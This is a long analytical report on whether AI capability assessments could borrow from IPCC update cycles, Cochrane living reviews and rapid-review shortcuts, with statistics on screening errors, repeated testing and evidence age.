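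A ten-year cycle with an update after five years would give authors more time for the full assessment, but the broad judgement could be ten years old before anyone reopened it. Governments would also have to decide what counts as an update. If they approved each update line by line, it could in effect become another assessment.

Keeping the seven-year cycle and adding special reports for each stocktake would give governments the most relevant findings on time, but the sixth cycle showed the drawback of this approach. According to Carbon Brief's *IPCC*, a more radical option raised in Istanbul was to replace the full assessment with a series of short special reports. Delegates preferred the usual format. Such a series could cover each subject on time but still leave gaps between the reports, or use different assumptions in each.

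In Bangkok, India and Saudi Arabia instead asked for fixed timelines, and India proposed seven years. A fixed cycle would avoid another IPCC dispute over dates, but it would make the mismatch with the stocktake permanent.

### Refreshing the numbers every year

A group led by Piers Forster of the University of Leeds has not waited for governments to settle this. Since 2023, it has published a yearly paper that updates the sixth assessment's main numbers. The fourth paper, *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), tracks 12 sets of indicators, from emissions to sea level, using more than 40 datasets.

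The group uses methods that the IPCC has already assessed and changes them only for new data or clear improvements. It does not try to reproduce the rest of the assessment or consider fundamentally different approaches. Readers can therefore compare each year's figures with the IPCC's, because most of the differences come from changes in the climate or better data rather than new methods. Besides compiling measurements, Forster and colleagues estimate how much of the warming people have caused, which otherwise gets a full IPCC assessment only every six to eight years.

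The sixth assessment put human-caused warming at 1.07°C for 2010–2019. Forster and colleagues put it at 1.24°C for 2016–2025, and at 1.37°C for 2025 alone. They submitted the paper on 14 April 2026, and the journal published it on 11 June, after a public review. The temperature data ran to the end of 2025, 162 days before publication. Complete figures for greenhouse gas emissions ran only to 2024.

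This work is quick, but it needs many people. The paper's 73 authors, almost as many as the special report on 1.5°C had, include both co-chairs of the sixth cycle's physical science group. From 2026, the European Union's Copernicus climate service contracts the work, according to EU Reporter. This should make it less dependent on volunteers. The updates also depend on satellites and ocean instruments, and Forster and colleagues warn that funding decisions threaten some of these.

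Even a numerical update involves judgement. Global emissions in 2023 were 56.3 billion tonnes by the method used in the IPCC's sixth assessment, but 45.7 billion by a method aligned with countries' own inventories, mainly because the two methods treat forests and other land differently. Forster and colleagues keep the IPCC method for their main series and report the alternative figures alongside it.

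The remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before warming passes a given limit, is more sensitive to such choices. For an even chance of staying below 1.5°C, the sixth assessment put it at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020, and the 2025 edition of the yearly paper put it at 130 billion from the start of 2025. Emissions over those five years account for roughly 200 billion tonnes of the fall, and much of the rest came from newer estimates and revised methods. No government has approved the lower figure, but a minister who still used the official one would badly overestimate the remaining budget.

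### What carries over to AI

The division of labour is the most useful part for AI. In a full assessment, experts could settle how to measure something and what the measure means. A smaller team could then update the figures without reopening every judgement. Printing an old and a new measure side by side would also help. When METR switched to new tasks, its estimated doubling time shortened for largely the same models, so a reader who saw only the new figure might have thought progress had sped up.

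AI has no equivalent of the agreed methods, however. Climate scientists can compare today's temperatures with those of 1850–1900, and warming does not require new thermometers, whereas METR has to replace its tasks as models improve. The main measures of AI capability also each come from a single organisation, which chooses the tasks and revises the calculations itself. An AI assessment could adopt some of these measures as standard, but it would have to plan to replace them within a cycle.

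AI capabilities also change much faster than the climate. At the current 0.27°C per decade, human-caused warming would take about twenty years to grow by half from the sixth assessment's figure. METR's time horizon grows by half in 77 days at its rate since 2023. A yearly update, which is frequent for the climate, is therefore slow for AI capabilities. New climate figures also rarely overturn the IPCC's explanation of what is happening, whereas a new AI result can change the judgement, as Claude Mythos Preview did for decisions about who should have access to a model. An official would not know what to conclude from a table of updated scores.

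The IPCC's special report format would be far too slow for most questions about AI capabilities. Time horizons would double five or six times in the 24 months that the 1.5°C report took from outline to publication. The format is better suited to subjects that change more slowly, such as AI's effects on employment, where there would be time for a broader review and for governments to agree on the wording.

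AI assessors can more easily avoid the dispute over dates. The IPCC's member governments negotiate each timetable by consensus, so a government that dislikes what a report may contain can argue about when it should appear. The UN's AI panel already has a mandate for its reports and briefs, so its members can publish on time even if some governments want them to wait.

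## How does a living review stay current, and what does that cost?

Forster's group updates the main climate figures every year but does not update the rest of the IPCC's assessment. Some medical researchers try to keep a whole review current, including its conclusions. In *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), Elliott, Turner and colleagues proposed an online review whose authors continually search for new studies and revise the text when they find some. In research on brain and spinal injuries, Elliott, Turner and colleagues had found that the median wait between a study's publication and its appearance in a review ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. They wanted to replace occasional bursts of intense work with steady, moderate work.

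Cochrane published five pilot living reviews in 2017 and 2018, and detailed guidance in December 2019. In November 2026, it added its first chapter on living reviews to its Handbook, a manual for people who write systematic reviews.

### From a monthly search to a new version

Cochrane (2019) requires a complete, peer-reviewed "baseline" review before continual updating begins, so a living review doesn't provide a first answer any sooner than an ordinary one. The review team also states in advance how often they will search, what will make them publish an update, when they will reconsider their search methods and when they will stop.

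Each month, an information specialist (a librarian or other expert in searching research databases) runs the same searches in three databases of studies and two registries of clinical trials. The registries list trials that are still running, which tells the authors what evidence to expect. The specialist removes duplicates and at least two authors screen the rest. The team can check other sources, such as regulators' websites, every three or six months. The next step depends on what they find:

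| Result of the search | What the authors do | What readers see |
|---|---|---|
| No new studies | Nothing more | A new search date |
| New studies that are unlikely to change the conclusions | Keep them for a later version, if an editor agrees | The search date and the number of studies waiting |
| New studies that are likely to change the conclusions | Analyse them and publish a new version | A notice that an update is coming, then the update |

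Because the monthly searches continue while an update is in preparation, the authors may be answering reviewers' comments on one version while analysing data for the next. If they expect many new studies, they can publish at fixed intervals instead. The pilot with the most new evidence published every four months.

The status notices are the quickest part of the system. If the authors search every 30 days and report the result within another 30, the average evidence age is 30 + 15 = 45 days by the earlier formula. But readers learn from a notice only that a study exists, and have to wait for the next version to learn how it affects the conclusions.

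Deciding when to publish that version is harder than searching. According to Cochrane, nobody has established how large a change in the results justifies an update. The authors can predict whether the new studies will matter, or add them to the analysis and see. A reversal of the effect, a change in how certain the evidence is or a newly discovered serious harm may justify an update. The people making this judgement would also have to write the update, which is a good reason to require an editor's approval when they decide to wait.

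Peer review can also depend on the size of the change. Elliott and colleagues suggested no review for a new search date, an editor's check for minor additions, and fast but full peer review when the conclusions change. F1000Research's *How to Publish* has a similar rule, under which the result of the search determines whether a new round of review begins. Cochrane lets reviewers read only the sections that have changed, and suggests keeping the same reviewers for about a year. Reading only the new paragraphs saves time, but a reviewer can easily miss a contradiction with an old one.

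### Which questions justify a living review?

Cochrane's guidance takes three conditions from a 2017 paper by Elliott's group, and a review should meet all of them:

- The question is a priority for people who make decisions.
- The existing evidence leaves important uncertainty.
- Researchers are likely to produce new evidence that could change the conclusions.

A treatment that several large trials have already shown to work does not qualify for a living review, because one more trial would hardly change the answer. An uncertain question that nobody is studying does not qualify either, because the monthly searches would find nothing.

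Authors should stop updating a living review when one of the conditions no longer holds, or when they run out of money or people. Cochrane recommends checking this every year. Ideally, the authors publish a final update that tells readers when and why the review stopped being a living one.

Many living reviews have not met all three conditions, or have not shown that they did. *Compliance with existing standards* (Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues) examined 23 living reviews from Cochrane and 23 from elsewhere, all from before mid-2022. Ten of the Cochrane reviews clearly met all three conditions, and none of the non-Cochrane reviews did. The researchers relied on what review authors reported, so some reviews may have met the conditions without saying so. In a smaller sample from 2025, four of five Cochrane reviews and one of five others met the conditions.

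### The problem with testing the data repeatedly

Medical researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it would occur less than 5% of the time when the treatment has no effect. One test of a useless treatment therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. A team that repeats the test whenever a new trial appears has a higher chance of getting at least one false positive.

Each time a living review retests its accumulated data, the chance of at least one false positive grows. If the evidence arrives in equal batches and each test uses a 5% threshold, that chance is 8% after two tests, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 25% after twenty. It would grow faster if each test used separate data, reaching 23% after five tests (1 − 0.95^5). It grows more slowly in a living review because each test reuses all the earlier data, so the results tend to agree.

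A team that searches monthly will not necessarily test monthly, because the result changes only when there is new data. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found that 16 reviews of treatment and prevention included a median of five studies each. Even a team that retested after every study would usually have faced an error rate of around 14%, which is still almost three times the rate most readers would assume.

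Early estimates are also unstable, because one unusual result can dominate a review of only two or three small trials. The first estimate to reach statistical significance often exaggerates the effect, because it reached significance partly by chance.

One remedy is to make each test stricter. For five equally spaced tests, a threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. Other methods start with a very strict threshold and relax it as data accumulate. *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, the plan for a living review that began in April 2020, combined weekly searches with Trial Sequential Analysis, a method of this kind. It compares the data collected so far with the amount needed for a reliable answer.

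The other main remedy is Bayesian statistics, in which researchers state which effects they consider plausible, then revise that view as data arrive. If they initially doubt that the effect is large, a few early trials can't change their conclusion much. But somebody has to choose the starting view, and critics may suspect that the choice determined the answer.

Researchers disagree about whether reviews need stricter tests. Elliott and colleagues described them as controversial because they focus on whether an effect exists, whereas a review should estimate how large it is. The tests come from clinical trials, where investigators have to decide whether to stop. Reviewers can't stop a trial, and they can simply report the estimate and its uncertainty. Results that get attention because they have just passed a threshold also exaggerate the effect, and making the threshold stricter doesn't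 remove that exaggeration.

But doctors may change treatments after the first significant result, and researchers may then struggle to justify another trial that could correct it. The case for a stricter test is therefore strongest when authors publish an update because a result has become significant. If they publish every four months regardless, readers also see the versions that found nothing new, and a chance result stands out less.

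### How many living reviews are kept up to date?

Living reviews seemed ideal for the COVID-19 pandemic. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, counted 97 on the disease by November 2022. Cochrane had published 25 by June 2023. When De Silva and colleagues checked them that month, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once and four more than once.

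This was better than average. De Silva and colleagues cite surveys in which about a quarter of 64 living reviews on COVID-19, and 38% of 213 living reviews on all subjects, had been updated. Even among ordinary Cochrane reviews from 2010, 43% had been updated by June 2017, according to *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence*. Those reviews had about seven years to be updated, while the oldest COVID-19 reviews had only three, so the living reviews were updated sooner. But readers don't expect an ordinary review to be updated every few months.

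The updates were also slow. The median time from search to publication was 152 days, and reviews that were updated had a median of 410 days between versions. If these medians are typical, the evidence was on average 357 days old when someone read it (the 152-day lag plus half of the 410 days between versions). The average was 240 days for the 2025 AI Safety Report, which was not called a living review. Updating every four months would have cut the reviews' average to about 213 days, but 152 of those would still have come from the publication lag, which more frequent updates don't shorten.

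De Silva and colleagues checked 16 of the reviews for missing trials, using a list of randomised trials kept for Australia's COVID-19 treatment guidelines. Of 241 relevant trials, 118 were assessed in the reviews, four were listed as waiting for assessment, and 119 were not mentioned. Most of these had come out after the latest version of the relevant review, and together they had over 22,000 participants. Another 49, with over 14,000 participants, came out between the review's submission and its publication.

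A review's conclusions can still be right when trials are missing, and most of the authors De Silva and colleagues interviewed thought theirs still held. But six of the 12 updated reviews reported a change in their conclusions in the latest version, compared with 8 of 204 ordinary Cochrane reviews with updates and pooled results. The difference is partly due to selection, since some teams had promised to publish updates only when something important changed. Even so, it suggests that readers of a review on a fast-moving subject shouldn't assume that a lack of updates means nothing has changed.

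Twenty of the 25 reviews were still described as living in June 2023, and seven of those had gone more than a year without a new version. De Silva and colleagues call such neglected reviews "zombie" reviews. Only one review, on the antiviral Paxlovid, gave readers access to studies found after publication, in a public spreadsheet.

The pattern extends beyond Cochrane. *Tailored PRISMA 2020 flow diagrams for living systematic reviews* covers 76 living reviews with a median of two publications each, sometimes including the initial plan. *Methods of conduct and reporting of living systematic reviews*, the plan for a survey of such reviews, proposes that a review should lose its living status if it goes three times its planned update interval without an update. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* reports that 42% of reviews with a schedule had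 passed that limit, and that none of the 76 had published a notice of retirement.

### Why the updates stopped

The routine work can be light, but the amount varies widely. In *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews*, Millard, Synnot and colleagues (2019) studied six pilot reviews through interviews with 27 people and monthly surveys of the teams. Each month's search produced between 3 and 300 records to screen. Authors spent between 5 minutes and 32 hours a month on their review, and information specialists spent between half an hour and six hours. Two to four authors maintained each review. If four authors each worked 32 hours, the team would spend 128 hours a month, close to one full-time job.

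As of 2019, nobody had compared the cost of continually updating a review with the cost of occasional large updates. Cochrane thought continual updating might be more efficient for some topics but advised teams to budget cautiously.

De Silva and colleagues interviewed six authors, who had worked on 14 of the 25 COVID-19 reviews. These authors had begun with great enthusiasm, but then the pandemic eased, their normal jobs resumed and their funding ended. Those who also treated patients found it especially hard to continue. One team gave up because new studies of diagnostic tests kept repeating the weaknesses of earlier ones, so screening them took time without improving the answer.

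Delays at Cochrane made matters worse. Of the 19 versions with known dates that authors submitted before October 2021, Cochrane published 18 within three months. It published none of the 13 later submissions that quickly, and ten took more than six months. Authors blamed the delays on changes in how Cochrane organised its editing. One said that an update was out of date by the time it appeared, and the team was already working on the next.

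Researchers also have a career reason to stop updating a review. Under the system Cochrane described in 2019, each update counted as a separate publication. This gave researchers a longer list of papers but divided the citations among the versions, so each looked less influential. Some researchers on the pilot reviews also had hardly any work to do on an update, which makes it difficult to decide who should still be listed as an author.

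A stable team can keep a living review going for years. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) describes a Cochrane review that produced three full updates from 30 monthly searches, or one for every ten searches. A funder should therefore expect to pay mostly for months that don't produce a new version.

### Living guidelines

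A living guideline applies the same method to recommendations. Besides tracking the evidence, a panel has to decide what doctors should do in response and revise that advice when its conclusion changes.

Australia's COVID-19 treatment guidelines were updated weekly, and their list of trials was complete enough for De Silva and colleagues to use it as the standard for judging Cochrane's reviews. The guideline team had a narrow subject that excluded vaccines, diagnostic tests and risk factors. It also had an obvious audience, whereas Cochrane review authors were often unsure whether anyone used their work, and one said her government was largely unaware of it. Golob and colleagues examined 46 living reviews and found that clinical guidelines had cited only 10. A direct link to a guideline gives a team a reason to finish each update and a deadline for doing so.

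The approach has since spread to slower-moving subjects. *The living guidelines handbook*, an Australian guide, lists members including organisations for stroke, diabetes, kidney disease, arthritis and cancer. According to *AI-Augmented Clearinghouse to Facilitate Evidence-Based Decision-Making and Social Spending*, the World Health Organization and its regional counterpart for the Americas have also committed to living evidence. The COVID-19 reviews are a reason to judge such commitments by when updates are published.

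### Would the method work for AI?

Many questions about AI meet all three conditions for a living review. Governments need the answers, researchers keep producing relevant evidence, and the UN panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions. The hard part is combining the evidence after reviewers have found it.

Medical researchers can pool trials because many trials measure the same outcome, such as deaths within a month. AI studies differ in the tasks they set, the software around the model and the standard for success, as the studies behind the two-hour and half-hour figures for coding tasks did. A review team could still list such studies and describe them in words, but it could not rerun a pooled analysis to see whether a new study changed the result. It would have to rely entirely on its own judgement to decide whether to update the review.

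Pooling can mislead even when the outcomes match, because AI systems keep changing. Suppose a team adds a new time-horizon measurement every day and averages those from the past year. The typical measurement would be six months old. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the average would understate the current time horizon by a factor of about 2.3, even if the team added each measurement immediately. More data would narrow the margin of error without bringing the average closer to the truth. In medicine, by contrast, researchers can still learn something from a ten-year-old drug trial about the drug patients take today.

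Repeated testing also causes a different problem in AI, where evaluators collect fresh data each time they test a new model for a dangerous ability, so false alarms accumulate faster than in a living review. The top-ranked model in Epoch AI's index changed 12 times in less than two years. If none of those 12 models had the ability and each test had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46%. Medicine's remedy, a stricter threshold, would reduce that chance but make a real danger easier to miss. It could do more harm than good here, because a false alarm about a model may only lead a company to add safeguards it didn't need, whereas a false positive in medicine may expose patients to a useless treatment.

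The method is better suited to studies of how AI affects people, such as trials that measure how long workers take to finish a task with and without AI. These studies often have comparison groups and outcomes in common. Reviewers could record which model each study used and compare results from one generation of models with the next, instead of averaging them all.

Some AI resources already work partly like living reviews. METR's public list of time horizons and Epoch AI's index both grow as new models arrive. But METR's list went five months without a new entry in 2026, and without a published schedule, readers couldn't tell whether an update was late. Both resources are also collections of measurements, so a government official would still need someone to interpret them.

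The UN panel's brief on AI agents contains a judgement, and the panel has promised to revise the brief. But it hasn't set a search schedule or an update trigger, so the brief isn't a living review by Cochrane's standard.

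## How much accuracy does a rapid review lose?

An ordinary systematic review, which has to precede a living one, takes an average of 67 weeks from the registration of a protocol (a plan that fixes the method in advance) to publication, according to *Rapid reviews may produce different results to systematic reviews* (Marshall, Marshall and colleagues, 2019). Rapid reviewers aim to finish within weeks or months by skipping or simplifying some of the steps. Medical researchers have tested these shortcuts and found that they usually don't change the conclusion, but the risk that they will varies greatly from one shortcut to another and is higher when few studies exist.

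### Which steps get shorter

*Updated recommendations for the Cochrane rapid review methods guidance for rapid reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and colleagues, 2024) is Cochrane's current guidance. *Rapid Reviews* (Garritty, Hamel and Nussbaumer-Streit, 2026), a tutorial by three of the same authors, explains the guidance step by step and gives teams up to six months.

| Step | Full Cochrane review | Rapid review |
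|---|---|---|
| Search | At least three databases plus other sources, as extensive as possible | At least two databases; limits on date, language or type of study if the authors justify them |
| Screening | Two people check every record | Two people check a sample, such as 20%, and one person does the rest if they agree closely |
| Copying out the data | Usually two people | One person, with a second to verify |
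| Assessing bias | Usually two people | One person, with a second to verify |
| Combining the results | A meta-analysis, which pools the results statistically, where the data allow | A written summary at minimum |

Rapid review teams also narrow the question, ideally to no more than seven main outcomes. They must still assess bias, which means checking whether flaws in a study's design could have distorted its results. They must report every shortcut and the reason for it, so that readers can allow for the risk. Software, including language models, may help with tasks such as screening if people check its output.

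The time each shortcut saves is less clear. Using one screener instead of two cuts screening time by about 60%, according to *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening*. But librarians in a survey that Marshall and colleagues cite took an average of five hours to adapt a search to another database, which is very little in a 67-week project. Rapid reviews may be quick largely because an experienced team has a deadline and a narrow question. If so, governments could get much of the speed without giving up any accuracy.

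### One screener instead of two

Screeners read titles and abstracts to decide which studies might be relevant. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 280 people, after a training exercise, made 24,942 decisions about 2,000 abstracts on an online platform. The correct answers came from two published systematic reviews. Sensitivity, the share of relevant studies found, was 86.6% for single screeners and 97.5% for pairs. Pairs also let through more irrelevant abstracts, 31% compared with 21%, so a team with two screeners has about 100 more papers to read in full for every 1,000 irrelevant abstracts.

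Experienced screeners often miss fewer relevant studies, but not always. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* found four evaluations of experienced screeners, covering 23 single screenings. The median share of relevant studies missed was 5%, with a range of 0 to 58%, according to *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools*. One of the four evaluations found that single screening changed no conclusions, and another found substantial changes in three of six screenings.

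Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid review*, consider a single experienced screener acceptable. The wide range suggests that experience alone is a weak guarantee of accuracy. Having two people screen the same sample first, as Cochrane recommends, should expose a careless screener before they screen the rest, though it won't reveal studies that both people wrongly reject.

### Searching fewer databases

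Nussbaumer-Streit, Klerings and colleagues (2018), in *Abbreviated literature searches were viable alternatives to comprehensive searches*, tested shorter searches on 60 Cochrane reviews. They ran 14 searches for each review, 840 in all, using different combinations of three large medical databases, with and without checking the reference lists of the studies found. When a search missed studies, they recalculated the results without them and asked the review's authors whether their conclusion would change.

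When the team searched only the database Embase, 27% of conclusions changed or became less certain. This fell to 8% when they searched all three databases and the reference lists. Conclusions reversed in about 2% of reviews when the team searched two databases, or one database and the reference lists.

The team had decided in advance to accept a shorter search only if they could rule out changes in more than 10% of reviews. The 2% figure met that standard because its margin of error reached only 9%, but the 8% figure did not, because its margin reached 18%. A shorter search is therefore fairly safe for someone who only needs to know whether a treatment helps or harms, but not for someone who also needs to know how certain the answer is.

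Ewald, Klerings and colleagues (2020), in *Abbreviated and comprehensive literature searches led to identical or very similar effect*, compared effect estimates from shorter and full searches for 47 of the same reviews. Depending on the shorter search used, the estimate was identical in 34% to 79% of the reviews, and it reversed or became impossible to calculate in 6% to 13%. The shorter searches did not consistently make treatments look better or worse, but they made the estimates slightly less precise.

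Marshall and colleagues simulated harsher shortcuts on 2,512 Cochrane meta-analyses covering 16,088 studies. For each shortcut, they removed the studies it would have missed and recalculated the odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome, such as death, with and without the treatment. The table omits changes between 5% and 20%.

| Shortcut | Changed by less than 5% | Changed by 20% or more | No usable data left |
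|---|---|---|---|
| Only studies listed in PubMed | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| Only the last 20 years | 71% | 10% | 11% |
| Only the last 10 years | 39% | 18% | 30% |
| Only the last 5 years | 19% | 19% | 49% |
| Only trials with at least 100 people | 46% | 15% | 25% |
| Only the largest trial | 34% | 43% | 2% |

A review that finds no data is less dangerous than one that gives a wrong estimate. It is unlikely to mislead anyone and may prompt a fuller search, while an estimate that is wrong by 30% looks just like a correct one. Relying on the largest trial is therefore riskier than it appears from its 2% in the last column. However, no shortcut turned a statistically significant benefit into a significant harm, or the reverse, in more than two of the 2,512 meta-analyses.

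The simulation probably understates the risk of searching only PubMed, a free index of medical papers. Marshall and colleagues assumed a search would find every relevant study in PubMed. But in an analysis of 120 reviews that they cite, MEDLINE, PubMed's main component, contained 92% of the relevant articles, and the reviewers' MEDLINE searches found only 73%.

However, some of the changed results may have been closer to the truth, because some of the extra evidence in a full review is poor. Among studies missing from PubMed, 65% had a high or unclear risk of bias in how they randomly assigned patients to treatments, compared with 49% of those in PubMed.

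### When would missing studies change the conclusion?

Suppose that 40 relevant studies exist and the search finds all of them. Gartlehner and colleagues' figures then give the following results, if each study is equally likely to be missed and the errors are independent:

| | One screener | Two screeners |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number missed | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Range allowing for the margin of error | 3.5 to 7.8 | 0.5 to 2.0 |
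| Chance of missing none | 0.3% | 36% |
| Chance of missing one particular study | 13.4% | 2.5% |

A single screener will almost certainly miss something, but that matters less than it sounds. If k of n equally weighted studies are missing, the average effect shifts by

k / (n − k) × (average of all studies − average of the missing studies)

If a rapid review misses five of the 40 studies, its estimate shifts by one-seventh of the difference between the average of all 40 and the average of the missing five. For example, suppose a treatment cuts deaths by 10% on average across all 40 studies, but the five missing studies found no effect. The rapid review's estimate would then be a cut of 11.4%. For the estimate to be 5%, the five missing studies would have to show an average cut of 45%.

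With 35 studies instead of 40, the margin of error would grow by about 7%, since it shrinks with the square root of the number of studies (√(40/35) = 1.07). That could make a result lose statistical significance, but only if it was already close to the threshold.

The conclusion is less secure when much of the data comes from one study. If one large trial includes half of all the patients, a single screener has a 13.4% chance of missing it and losing half the data. The same risk applies when only one study reports a rare side effect.

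Missing a study can also change the result more when a review includes few studies, and reviews usually include far fewer than 40. The meta-analyses in Marshall and colleagues' simulation had a median of four. In a review of four studies, a single screener has a 44% chance of missing at least one, compared with 10% for two screeners, and each study is a quarter of the evidence. A team should therefore consider how many relevant studies it expects to find before choosing a single screener.

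### Rapid and full reviews of the same question

In practice, rapid reviews combine several shortcuts, and the losses in accuracy add up. Affengruber, Wagner and colleagues (2020), in *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening*, ran a shortened database search for each of three Cochrane reviews then in progress. Three people independently screened the results and checked reference lists, producing three rapid reviews of each topic. The researchers then asked the Cochrane authors what they would have concluded from the studies each person found.

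| Subject | Abstracts screened, full review | Abstracts screened, rapid review | Relevant studies found | Same conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A drug for Hodgkin's lymphoma | 675 | 98–100 | 3 of 3 each time | 3 of 3 |
| Timing of hormone treatment for prostate cancer | 19,380 | 196–204 | 4, 5 and 6 of 10 | 3 of 3, with less certainty |
| Cash payments to poor households | 30,453 | 387–434 | 8, 9 and 10 of 21 | 1 of 3 |

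On prostate cancer, the rapid reviewers screened about 1% as many abstracts as the full review and reached the same conclusion with around half of the trials. On cash payments, two of the three rapid reviews had too little information to support any conclusion, mainly because the database search found only seven of the 21 studies. The other 14 were in journals that PubMed did not index or were not published in journals. Single screening also did worse than in Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, missing a median of 31% of the relevant studies across the second and third subjects.

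Comparisons of published reviews are more reassuring. According to *Methods for Developing Evidence Reviews in Short Periods of Time*, rapid reviews of new medicines and technologies in Scotland reached the same main conclusion as fuller reviews by NICE, which advises the English health service, in 20 of 21 cases. Marshall and colleagues cite a comparison of 16 pairs of reviews that found important differences in two cases. In one, the full review had left out a key study, and in the other, the rapid reviews failed to highlight a link with early deaths.

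A rapid review and a systematic review can still reach opposite conclusions. *A scoping review of rapid review methods* describes a rapid review that found potato peel effective for treating burns and a systematic review that found it ineffective, although both teams had searched the literature for the same dates.

These comparisons cover only a few pairs of reviews, which were not a random sample. Two reviews can also agree and both be wrong, because they draw on many of the same studies. Even full reviews are an inexact standard. *Evaluation of the replicability of systematic reviews with meta-analyses* repeated the last stage of screening for several reviews and reached a different decision on 13 of 185 papers. In eight of those cases, the people repeating the work had incomplete, incorrect or ambiguous criteria, a problem that using two careful screeners would not have fixed.

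### What happened during COVID-19

Many reviews early in the pandemic took shortcuts without saying so. *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic* rated nearly all of 18 early systematic reviews "critically low" on AMSTAR 2, a standard checklist for review methods. Appraisers rated only 26% of 584 reviews that had appeared by 10 July 2020 as high quality, although their authors called most of them systematic. Another 25% lacked basics such as a clear question or a search that others could repeat. Of the 439 reviews that met the minimum standard, only 24% reported having two people screen the studies independently.

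These ratings measure methods and reporting, so a poorly rated review may still have reached the right conclusion. But readers of an undeclared rapid review can't tell how much to trust it. Norway's rapid reviewers were more open. *Rapid reviews for rapid decision-making during the coronavirus disease (COVID-19) pandemic, Norway* explains that every review carried a warning that its authors might have overlooked key evidence or misjudged it.

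One of the Norwegian reviews also shows why a shortcut can be worth some loss of accuracy. The review, published on 26 March 2020, examined how age and existing illnesses affect the severity of COVID-19, and it included three studies that could separate the two effects. An update three weeks later included 12. A single screener would be expected to miss one or two of those 12, but even a perfectly thorough review in March would have lacked nine.

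Cochrane's living reviews of COVID-19 also left out about half of the relevant trials, mostly because the trials were newer than the reviews. When evidence arrives this quickly, a thorough but old review can miss far more than a hasty new one. In a slow field, a few extra months bring little new evidence, so there is less reason to risk the errors of a rapid review.

### How much error will decision-makers accept?

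Wagner, Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues (2017), in *Trading certainty for speed*, asked people who write medical guidelines or make decisions about health policy to choose between a systematic review that would take 18 months and always be right and a rapid review that would take three months but might give a wrong answer. For each of three imaginary decisions, respondents stated the highest risk of a wrong answer they would accept, from 0 to 50%.

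The median answer from the 325 eligible respondents was 10%, and the middle half of answers ran from 5% to 15%. For a decision about heart drugs that doctors already prescribed widely to prevent disease, the median fell to 6.5%. That is understandable, since the decision was not urgent and older drugs were available.

Whether rapid reviews meet a 10% limit depends on what counts as a wrong answer. A two-database search easily meets it if only a reversed conclusion counts. None of the searches that Nussbaumer-Streit and colleagues tested reliably meets it if a loss of certainty counts too. Searching only PubMed comes close if a wrong answer means that the estimated effect changes by at least 20% or all the data are lost. Wagner and colleagues let respondents imagine the error for themselves, so we can't tell from the 10% which standard to use.

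The survey also simplified the choice, since real systematic reviews are sometimes wrong. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so the answers may not represent decision-makers in general. People may also accept a higher risk if they can revisit the decision. In the interviews reported in *Fit for purpose*, users who saw a use for the quickest reviews mostly regarded them as "placeholders" that could help them decide whether to commission a full one.

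### Why the figures are only a partial guide to AI

These experiments all measure how far a rapid review falls short of a full one, but AI assessments usually have no full review to compare with. The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel's reports are syntheses in which experts select the evidence they consider most important. Such reports usually have no protocol, exhaustive search or formal appraisal of each study's bias. A Key Update is therefore a shorter expert synthesis with lighter outside review, not a shortened systematic review. Without a list of all the relevant studies, nobody can calculate what share of them a report has missed.

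Some of the medical figures are probably too optimistic for reviews of AI evidence. The search on cash payments failed because most of the evidence was outside the main database. Much of the evidence on AI is in preprints, company reports and pages such as METR's list of time horizons. Assessors who searched only journals could miss most of what they need, even if they screened the results carefully.

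Limiting a search by date probably does less harm in AI than in medicine. It was among the worst shortcuts in Marshall and colleagues' simulation because old drug trials are still informative. For a question about what the best models can do now, leaving out a five-year-old study may even make the answer more accurate. But a date limit would be a mistake for questions about how people adapt to new technology, because older studies are still useful there.

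The arithmetic for the 40 studies also assumes that the conclusion is an average. Many important claims about AI concern whether any system can do something dangerous, and a single study can settle that. If 39 of 40 studies report failures and one shows that a model can do it, one screener has a 13.4% chance of missing that study, and two screeners have a 2.5% chance. A second screener therefore matters more for claims that AI can't do something than for estimates of its average effect.

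AI assessors could estimate how much they miss without conducting a full review. Marshall and colleagues checked how completely they had matched studies to PubMed using capture–recapture, which epidemiologists use to estimate how many cases a disease register has missed. Two teams could apply it to an AI question by searching separately and comparing their lists. If one team finds 30 relevant studies, the other finds 24, and 20 are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 24 / 20 = 36. Together the teams have found 34, so about two are still missing, and the first team alone found roughly 83% of the estimated total.

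The estimate is reliable only if the searches are independent. Two teams that follow the same researchers and read the same newsletters will find many of the same studies, and the method will then underestimate how many studies both missed. Recruiting the second team from another country or discipline would reduce this problem. The teams could check just the one or two claims a government is most likely to act on, rather than a whole report.

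## How should preprints and company results be weighed?

Most evidence on the latest AI models reaches assessors as preprints, which are papers released before peer review, or as documents from the companies that built the models. Both come out early because nobody independent has to check them first. Without them, assessors would have little to say about current systems, so they have to decide how far to trust each preprint or company document.

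### Why journals are not enough

A figure for AI capabilities can go out of date before the paper reporting it passes peer review. Longpre and colleagues' audit of the data used to train AI came out as a preprint in October 2023 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* ten months later. Eloundou and colleagues' estimate of which jobs language models could affect took 15 months to go from preprint to *Science*. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, time horizons grow about fivefold in ten months and elevenfold in 15.

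The reference list of the 2026 AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, shows how much assessors depend on faster sources such as preprints and company reports. Its first 39 entries belong to a table of example systems, which relies mainly on companies. For 11 of the table's 12 language systems, the source is the developer's own report or model card. Of the 76 entries after the table's, 41 link to a preprint, though some of those papers have also passed review at a conference.

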